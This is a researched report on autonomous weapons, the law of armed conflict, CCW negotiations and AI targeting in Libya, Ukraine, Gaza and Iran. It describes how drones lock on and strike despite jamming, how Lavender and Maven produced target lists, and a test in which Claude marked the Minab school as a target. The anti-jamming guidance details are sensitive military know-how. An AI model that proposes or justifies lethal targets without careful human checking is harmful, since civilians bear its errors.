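# Autonomous weapons, AI and nuclear risk: what international governance has achieved

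## Autonomous weapons, nuclear command and the law that already applies

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have argued since 2013, mostly in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), about whether such weapons need their own rules. A separate debate concerns artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command and control, the arrangements through which a nuclear-armed state detects an attack, decides on a response and sends orders to its forces. As of early December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with either. The law of armed conflict still covers every weapon, old or new, and much of the diplomatic disagreement is about whether that law is enough.

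### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do after activation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets the laws of war, describes the mechanism in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the reading fits a "target profile", a generalised description of, say, one type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where, and most of the legal difficulty comes from this uncertainty. Such a weapon does not need AI, since a crude sensor wired to a fuse is enough. The description that government experts agreed in Geneva in September 2026 and the US Defense Department's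 directive on the subject also define these weapons by their function.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside this definition because a person watching the video feed picks the target and fires. The aircraft may steer itself, hold its position or fly home on its own without becoming an autonomous weapon. The ICRC also excludes missiles that only lock on to a target a person has already chosen.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, separates these systems from "decision-making" ones, which execute their choices without further human input, and concedes that the distinction is rather crude. It is crude because an officer who approves a computer's list at a few seconds per name has formally made the decision, but has perhaps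 done little more than that. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Definitions differ on whether automatic systems count as autonomous weapons. A landmine explodes when somebody steps on it, and a ship's close-in gun tracks and shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could. The British Ministry of Defence would call such devices automated, because under its definition an autonomous system must be able to decide on a course of action. France has used a stricter definition, under which a weapon must be able to change its own rules of operation. The ICRC, by contrast, treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons and counts close-in guns as autonomous in at least some of their modes.

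A broad definition of autonomous weapons would include guns that navies have relied on since the 1970s, and few governments would sign a treaty that outlawed those. A very narrow definition might leave a ban with almost nothing to prohibit. Many states and campaigners therefore favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The category most often proposed for prohibition is anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to target people rather than objects.

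### In, on and outside the loop

In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, described three degrees of human control in terms that are still used. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only when a person tells it to. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody acts after the weapon is activated.

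These labels describe a way of using a weapon more than the weapon itself. The crew of a close-in gun might approve each shot in one setting and only watch in another. A loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target to dive into, could send video to a pilot until jamming cuts the link and then rely on its own software. Speed can also make human supervision nominal. A sailor who may veto a gun's shot at a missile seconds from the hull is formally on the loop but has hardly any time to use the veto.

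A treaty that listed forbidden models would therefore leave many cases uncovered. Negotiators instead use the phrase "human judgement and control" for the human role that states should require in any use of an autonomous weapon, while campaigners prefer the stricter-sounding "meaningful human control". Because the human role can vary from one use to the next, it is also hard to establish what happened in a given strike. The Turkish outlet A News noted in November 2026 that public information does not always show how far a human took part.

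### Nuclear command as a chain

Nuclear command and control can be divided into five steps. Satellites and radars *sense* a possible launch. Officers and computers *assess* whether the signal is real, where the missiles came from and where they are heading. Military commanders *advise* the political leadership on the situation and the available responses. The leader, or whoever else holds the authority, *decides*. Communications networks *transmit* a coded order to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos, who check that it is genuine before acting on it.

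AI could be used at any of these links, and it could affect a launch decision without controlling the launch itself. If software wrongly classified a satellite reading, the error would affect every later step, even with a human making the final choice.

A nuclear launch system poses a different problem from an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to find its own target within its area of operation, whereas a nuclear missile normally flies to a target that people have assigned. The concern with nuclear launch is what information a leader receives before deciding and how long the leader has to think. Diplomats also handle the two subjects separately. The CCW deals with conventional arms, so it does not cover nuclear command. The UN General Assembly has taken up both subjects, but in different texts. Its 2025 list of draft disarmament resolutions included one devoted to the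 risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems.

### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, regulates how the parties to a war fight, regardless of who started it. Its fullest statement on the conduct of attacks is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. The ICRC regards the three central rules as customary law too, and therefore binding on states outside the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel.

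**Distinction** obliges the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a bus can qualify by its use. If the bus is carrying troops to the front, it loses that status when it returns to civilian service. People's status can change even faster. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack soldiers who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight) because they have surrendered or wounds have left them defenceless.

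**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. Commanders are judged on what was foreseeable when they made the decision.

**Precautions in attack** are the duties that put the other two rules into practice. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimize civilian harm, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

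All three presuppose that somebody assesses a particular situation, and an autonomous weapon puts time and distance between that person and the strike. The ICRC argues that the attack begins at activation, because no human makes an assessment afterwards. On that view, the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. The commander can do this only if the area is small, the period short and the type of target stable. The reasoning is persuasive, but it is not settled law, and the ICRC itself acknowledges that views differ on what constitutes an "attack" and when one starts.

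Suppose a commander wants to send loitering munitions against the mobile radars of an enemy air-defence system. Such radars are military objectives by nature, so they will probably still be military objectives when the munitions strike, but she must find out whether anything else nearby, such as a civilian airport's radar, emits a similar signal. She must also estimate where the radars may be when the munitions find them. If one could be next to an occupied apartment block, she can shrink the search area or shorten the flight until that is no longer possible, or cancel the attack. On the ICRC's reading, she may treat the radars as parts of one air-defence system when weighing the military advantage, provided the strikes belong to a single concerted attack. A munition she can recall is preferable, and if a piloted drone would do the job with less danger to civilians, the law may require her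 to use it. If the targets had been utility trucks borrowed by enemy soldiers, she probably could not have established that they were military objectives and would remain so until the strike, since fleeing civilians drive the same trucks.

Disagreement is sharpest over autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one can look much alike to a sensor, and the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. Others think this is too sweeping. The scholar Nathan Wood contends that specific autonomous systems can reliably tell military targets from protected people and objects in many cases, and that some already do. Both positions depend heavily on the setting, because a system's performance over an empty stretch of sea is weak evidence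 of how it would perform in a city.

The law also bans some weapons no matter how carefully they are used. Customary IHL prohibits any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC puts autonomous weapons in this class if their users cannot understand, predict or explain their behaviour, and compares using them to firing blindly. Machine learning adds to the concern, especially when a system keeps changing after activation.

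The Martens clause, named after a Russian diplomat at the 1899 Hague peace conference, applies where no agreement covers a case. Under the version in Article 1(2) of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, civilians and combatants in such cases remain protected by principles derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite the clause to argue that a machine that selects and kills people on its own is unacceptable even if no treaty mentions it. Lawyers have long disagreed about how much legal force the clause has. The cautious reading, that it preserves existing custom and guides the interpretation of other rules, is easier to defend than the claim that public revulsion alone can outlaw a weapon.

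### Reviewing a weapon before its use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review can lead to approval, rejection, or approval with conditions, such as a ban on use in towns. An ICRC factsheet recommends starting the review as early as possible and says procurement must follow the reviewer's finding, even if that means halting the programme.

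The review duty is strong on paper, but compliance looks poor. Buchan counts over 170 parties to the Protocol and cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries worldwide were known to carry out reviews. Article 36 creates no outside body to check them. The United States and Israel are not parties but do review their weapons, though the United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. The ICRC finds a second basis for the duty in the Geneva Conventions, whose first article obliges states to "ensure respect" for the law. Buchan partly agrees. He thinks that article requires a review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but not at the research stage, and that the review need only test the weapon against IHL, not against all the international law that binds the state.

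AI makes the reviewer's work harder. Lawyers have to understand test results and training processes well enough to judge how the weapon will behave, which even the developers of a neural network cannot always explain. The ICRC also holds that a state must review a weapon again whenever learning software changes how it selects or engages targets, so a system with frequent updates could need almost continuous review.

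### Where human rights law is stricter

International human rights law protects individuals against abuse by states, in peace and in war. IHL lets a soldier shoot a sleeping enemy combatant because of that person's status, whereas human rights law, which governs policing and border control, requires officials to justify force by what the particular person is doing. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), force must be absolutely necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the state must take precautions and remain accountable. When a weapon fires on a generalised profile, officials can hardly show that nothing short of force would have worked. The ICRC warns that anti-personnel autonomous weapons, once they exist, could spread to law enforcement, where their use would likely be incompatible with these rules.

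### What each kind of agreement binds a state to do

A treaty binds only the states that join it, normally by ratification. A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty, and states accept it separately. The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so the treaty as such does not bind the country. A UN General Assembly resolution on disarmament is a recommendation. It records governments' views and can start a negotiation, but voting for it creates no legal duty. Resolution 80/57 of 2025, for example, reaffirms that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot comply with IHL. That duty was already binding, and the resolution adds political weight to it. A political declaration is a public promise among the governments that endorse it. A state that breaks the promise may damage its reputation but does not break the law.

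In the talks, a "legally binding instrument" means a treaty or a protocol. Delegations were considering four options in 2018, and eight years later they still have not chosen one. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the options as a binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no new legal measures.

The CCW is the main venue for that choice. It has 128 parties and provides a framework for protocols on particular weapons. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two of them to join the convention. The CCW has no verification or enforcement mechanism, and its parties decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block agreement. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts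 (GGE), open to all parties, has discussed autonomous weapons. Its work feeds into annual meetings and periodic review conferences. By contrast, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, can adopt a text by vote and send it to the full Assembly. Every UN member has a seat on the committee. In October 2026, A News reported, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument to regulate autonomous weapons, but a CCW protocol would still require consensus.

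The formal steps since 2013, as recorded by Digital Watch, the UN disarmament office (UNODA), a UN transcript and A News, are these:

- **2013:** CCW parties agree to hold informal expert talks.
- **2014–2016:** Experts meet three times.
- **2016:** The Fifth Review Conference creates the GGE.
- **November 2017:** The GGE holds its first session.
- **2019:** CCW parties endorse guiding principles.
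- **December 2021:** The Sixth Review Conference meets.
- **2023:** CCW parties ask the GGE to draft elements of an instrument.
- **4 September 2026:** The GGE adopts its final report by consensus.
- **October 2026:** The First Committee calls for negotiations.
- **21 November 2026:** The Seventh Review Conference ends with a new GGE mandate for 2027 and 2028.

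## Attack drones in Libya and Ukraine

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from a March 2021 report by a UN Panel of Experts on Libya. It concerns fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, when forces of the UN-backed government, with Turkish military support, routed the troops of Khalifa Haftar, an eastern warlord. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage. According to the panel, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish loitering munition, hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel said such systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" and had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

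The word "find" is important because a munition that merely flies to a target somebody has picked would not count as an autonomous weapon. The panel therefore made a definite claim about the weapon's capability. KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, reported that soldiers can operate the Kargu-2 either manually or autonomously. But its maker, STM, denied that it could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

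The passage is much weaker as evidence of what happened on the road out of Tripoli. The "or" leaves open whether ordinary piloted drones carried out the attacks. The panel did not say which mode the Kargu-2s were in, and it did not report any deaths. Both *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, and Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) pointed this out within months. Later accounts of a Kargu-2 picking out and attacking a man go further than the panel did.

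### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

The war in Ukraine has produced far more evidence, mostly about a narrower kind of autonomy called terminal guidance. The most detailed account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials.

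Pilots in Ukraine fly small first-person-view (FPV) drones by watching live video from an on-board camera, and the radio link is the weak point. Jammers drown out the control signal with noise on the same frequencies. Russian units surround valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose control during the final approach, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. In an August 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a former drone operator explained that a steep dive is enough to break the satellite connection on some larger drones.

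The VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, deals with jamming in stages. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN that unlocks the targeting function. On the way to the front, the screen shows how bad the interference is. If it gets severe, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. The pilot then searches the video for a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. After that, the software steers without needing a signal, following the marked object through the camera, correcting the flight path and diving. If the link survives, the pilot can still adjust the drone's course towards the thinnest armour on a tank.

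A competing module from The Fourth Law uses one algorithm to track the target's movement and another to fly the drone, while a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. It costs about $50 to $100. Either product lets the pilot lock on from outside the jammer's range, which makes the jammer largely useless. With both, a person has looked at the specific target and decided to attack it.

CSIS puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent without such guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they are practitioners' estimates, and some of those practitioners sell the equipment. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. The same study gives highly skilled pilots a rate of 30 to 50 per cent without guidance, so the increase for them is closer to double, whereas for an ordinary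 conscript it may be fivefold. At a 12 per cent success rate a unit needs about eight drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs one or two, which is roughly the saving that Ukrainian units reported.

A "success" here means that the drone came down within what operators call a reasonable radius, so it probably hit the tank but not necessarily the part that would destroy it. The rates measure whether a drone reached the target its pilot had marked, so they don't measure distinction between civilian and military targets. A pilot who marks a farmer's van will also hit it more often.

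Guided drones were still rare when Bondar did her research. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. UNIAN reported that by August 2026 many Ukrainian drones had a target lock, although people still chose nearly all the targets.

### Drones that search for their own targets

In an area search, a person chooses a place and a type of target, and the software chooses which object to hit. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, describes a drone sent in a certain direction and told to hit the first warehouse it sees. Nobody has checked whether that warehouse holds shells or grain.

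This is technically a short step from terminal guidance. The drone already carries a camera and a computer that can keep an object in view, so it now needs a model trained to recognise classes of object and permission to act on a match. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares the camera image with preloaded examples but does not understand the situation as an operator would. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a joint investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, concludes that existing hardware and software already allow drones to carry out an entire mission without an operator. It adds that if the drones are cheap and numerous enough, an error rate of 25 per cent does not matter much to the side that launches them.

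Some systems fall between the two types. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), Vasyl Martyshchenko quotes a front-line user who praises AI's ability to spot a target from a kilometre away and put a box around it when the pilot may not see it at all. This raises the question of how much the pilot's approval then means, as does target-proposing software such as Israel's Lavender.

Expert opinion on whether area search had reached the battlefield changed within about a year. In March 2025 CSIS found no fully autonomous systems in the war in Ukraine. That June the Institute for the Study of War agreed, in *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, that drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. By April 2026 CSIS judged, in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous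 drone, the V2U.

The V2U is a small electric aircraft, about 1.2 metres across, that first appeared at the front in the spring of 2025. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* reports that it can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead that can wreck a vehicle. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2Us found an on-board computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but not the communications parts that an operator would need to control the aircraft. In flight, the drones kept going where signals could not reach them, and they seemed to pick targets independently and coordinate in groups by recognising markings painted on one another. This evidence suggests that the V2U is autonomous, but the technical analysis came from Ukraine and the second CSIS study used only open sources and interviews, so "likely autonomous"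 seems the right description.

The most closely examined attack took place on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones struck a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap model. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer's memory was not encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images the drone used to navigate and read code that they said showed the kinds of object it had been trained to attack. They believe that an operator programmed the petrol station as the destination and that the drone selected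 its target once it arrived, perhaps a propane tank.

This is stronger evidence than anything from Libya, but it has gaps. The experts, officials and forensic investigators were Ukrainian. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. According to OECD's *UN Raises Alarm Over AI-Powered Lethal Drones Causing Civilian Deaths in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, expressed deep concern about "reports" of the killings. That falls short of a UN finding. Somebody also chose the petrol station, so governments could argue about whether a drone that picks the tank has selected a target under the description agreed in Geneva two months later.

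The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that Ukraine has documented from such a drone. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe they are the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. But CSIS had already referred in April to civilian casualties from the V2U, so these deaths may not have been the first. They were a tiny share of that month's civilian toll. Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026) cites UN figures showing that short-range drones near the front alone killed 111 civilians.

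Ukraine is also working on area search. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-held Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths had been reported as of August 2026. In June, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry told New Scientist that ten fully autonomous drones had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers two years earlier, but no one has proved this. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, is better attested but seems to have involved only partial autonomy. Ukraine says that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the bases and the type of target long before, and a parked bomber is very unlikely to stop being a military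 objective.

### Why jamming rewards autonomy

Each side jams the other's drones, which gives both a reason to build drones that need no pilot. Beskrestnov expects that jamming will eventually cover all of Russia, as it does Ukraine, and that long-range drones on both sides will rely on what their cameras see. Under a treaty that required a person to supervise every weapon until impact, armies would therefore have to keep open the control link that their enemies are trying to cut. They would probably refuse to sign, or sign and then cheat. A rule that a person must choose the specific target before the link is lost would be much easier to accept, since terminal guidance already complies with it.

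The pressure is strong but can be resisted. Some FPV drones trail a fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot affect, so their pilots stay in control to the end. Trench Art says defenders can only shoot down a V2U or hide from it, while LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses decoys, which may draw away a drone that identifies targets by their appearance. Bondar's interviewees thought that AI was better than tired humans at seeing through decoys, provided that engineers kept retraining it on fresh images. If they are right, AI could lose that advantage each time the other side changes its paint.

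### Why outsiders can seldom prove autonomy

Investigators have little evidence to show whether a human chose a drone's target. Video of a drone diving at a truck looks the same whether a pilot or the software selected the truck. Recovered parts are ambiguous too. When Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson computer in a Russian Shahed-type drone, UNITED24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* reported only that it was "believed" to allow target recognition and terminal guidance. The same chip can do both, but target recognition might mean that the drone chooses what to attack, while terminal guidance might mean only that it follows a target a person chose.

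A missing antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio. It does not rule out control by cable, or a drone that flies to preset coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. To exclude those, investigators need the rest of the wreckage and ideally the code. In Zaporizhzhia they were unusually lucky, because several drones failed to explode and their computers were not encrypted. Ukrainian companies encrypt their drones' computers to stop Russia from copying them, and Russia has good reason to start doing the same.

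This is a serious difficulty for a treaty. Inspectors can count missile silos, but examining a drone in a warehouse would show them only its capabilities, which a software update might change. They would need other evidence of what it did on a given day, and the best record of who selected a target would be a log kept by the force that launched the drone. A government accused of an unlawful attack has little incentive to hand over that log, so any rule on human control would depend heavily on self-reporting unless states agreed to keep such logs and share them with others.

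### The military case and the worry about spread

One reason for Ukraine to pursue autonomy is that Russia has many more soldiers. CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders broadly agree that machines should replace their own soldiers in direct combat wherever possible. Autonomy could also help protect drone crews, who are targets themselves, because a crew that needs one attempt instead of eight gives the enemy less time to find it. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Operators controlled all of the machines remotely. More autonomy might let one operator run many machines at once. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says that "task-level" functions such as automatic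 tracking are already in everyday use.

Precision is a fair argument for terminal guidance, although accurate guidance does not ensure that the target was chosen correctly. It is a less convincing argument for area search over long distances. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might malfunction on the way and endanger civilians or friendly troops. He thought operators would remain necessary for years.

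The case for autonomy is easiest to make for defence against massed drones. Russia sends attack drones in large waves, and human operators tire or run out of time. In June 2026 Fedorov, then minister, announced an interceptor that automates 95 per cent of the process from launch to destruction, as Censor.NET reported in *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*. The operator still picks the incoming drone and gives the order. Even if that step were automated too, the weapon would be shooting at unmanned aircraft, which raises far fewer legal problems than shooting at people, although falling debris can still kill.

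The same qualities may make these weapons attractive to armed groups. The computers are ordinary commercial products. Nvidia does not sell its minicomputer in Russia, but Semafor notes that resellers do, and CSIS traced more than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems to companies based in the United States. Export controls that cannot keep such parts from a heavily sanctioned state are unlikely to keep them from a militia with a modest budget. Much of the software builds on open-source code. Training takes between half an hour and a day, so a group would no longer need the skilled pilots who are now hard to replace. The Molniya began with volunteers and civilian engineers working at what CSIS calls the "garage" level, before the Russian state paid for mass production.

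Some obstacles still slow the spread of autonomous targeting. Recognition models need good images of their targets and constant updating, and the war provides Ukraine with plenty of both. Rivals can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption slows anyone trying to extract the software from a captured one. States carried out the attacks described here, except in Libya, where a UN-backed government did so with a state's help. The spread of autonomous targeting to independent armed groups is therefore still a forecast. Terminal guidance will probably reach them first, because it is cheaper and the user only has to point it at a target.

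## Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

After the Zaporizhzhia attack, investigators had to work out whether a person had chosen the target. With a decision-support system, an officer formally approves each strike, but it is much harder to establish how closely the officer examined the target. Most of the public evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza and the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

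### Lists of people in Gaza

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, described a program of that name that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. The Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published the investigation. Its six anonymous sources were Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked firsthand with AI targeting, according to Progressive Hub, a website that reposted it. They said that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that the program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, along with their homes.

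A radar can be identified by its signal, but membership of an armed group often has no outward sign, so software has to infer it from other data about a person. That makes the human check important. The officers said they had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and no duty to find out why it had listed someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer, quoted in Longreads (2024), said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the target was a man.

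The Conversation describes two related programs. Habsora proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? tracked people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. An attack then endangers everyone in the house. According to an account on the news platform Nordot, the sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level Hamas member and as many as 100 in a strike on a commander. If they are right, people set those limits, and a more accurate Lavender would not have changed them. A fixed allowance for civilian deaths also fits badly with the proportionality rule, which requires a judgement about each attack.

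The Israeli military disputed most of this in a statement to the Guardian. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said military rules required analysts to examine every target independently and assess the expected civilian harm each time.

Both accounts accept that a computer tool helped to compile information on alleged militants. They differ on whether it produced the names and on how carefully officers checked them. All the numbers come from anonymous testimony, and the 20-second figure is one officer's description of a personal habit. Still, the sources had first-hand experience, and a rule requiring independent checks does not prove that officers made them under wartime pressure. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), published more than two years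 later, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, still wrote only that "reports" had linked military AI to serious harm in Gaza.

In 2021, before the war, a book appeared under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Its author wanted a machine to remove what he called a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. The book suggests that at least one senior officer saw human approval partly as a delay, though it is not evidence of how Lavender worked.

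### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

The United States has been much more open about its software. The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, grew out of a Pentagon project of 2017 to sort through drone footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how an operator uses it:

1. The system gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and other material on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
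2. Image-recognition models look for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. People are supposed to validate these labels.
3. The operator selects a target, and the software compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by distance, time and fuel.
4. The operator orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since barred after a dispute over how the military could use it. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders could ask the combined system for lists of a given type of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*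 (2026) adds that Claude drafted a legal justification for each strike. These drafts could save lawyers time, but they could also bias them toward finding a strike legal.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. By 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people could have had longer to consider each one, since many teams work in parallel and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war.

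Central Command confirmed to Bloomberg in the first week that the military was using AI in these operations (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools sifted through vast amounts of data in seconds. The number of targets the software found is less certain. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude suggested "hundreds" of targets. Some later accounts put the number at a thousand, apparently confusing targets suggested with targets struck. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told Democracy Now! that the thousand strikes were not "exclusively down to AI". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

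### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a total of 168. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016.

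More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. The first leaks suggested that AI was not to blame. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and former military officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed outdated data that people had fed into Maven. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, said that an intelligence analyst had flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people planning the strike because the military's systems did not communicate with one another.

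In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. Some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven to select targets, according to IBTimes UK's summary, *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. About nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published its report, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*, an Iranian summary of a Newsweek analysis from AhlulBayt News Agency.

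Both explanations could be true. Somebody failed to update a record, and staff who trusted the software may then have failed to question what it showed them. There is much stronger evidence for the outdated data than for the over-reliance, which outsiders know about only through reporting on an unpublished inquiry. No public evidence shows that an AI model analyzed the school and misclassified it as a military building.

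A model could make that mistake, though. In November 2026 the testing company Vals gave several models satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, in which the dividing wall was visible, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials when told the images were real and in 72 per cent when told they came from a video game. No other model did so more often. Vals used a simplified scenario and did not establish that any of these models played a part in the strike. Still, a reviewer who relied on such output would often start from a wrong answer.

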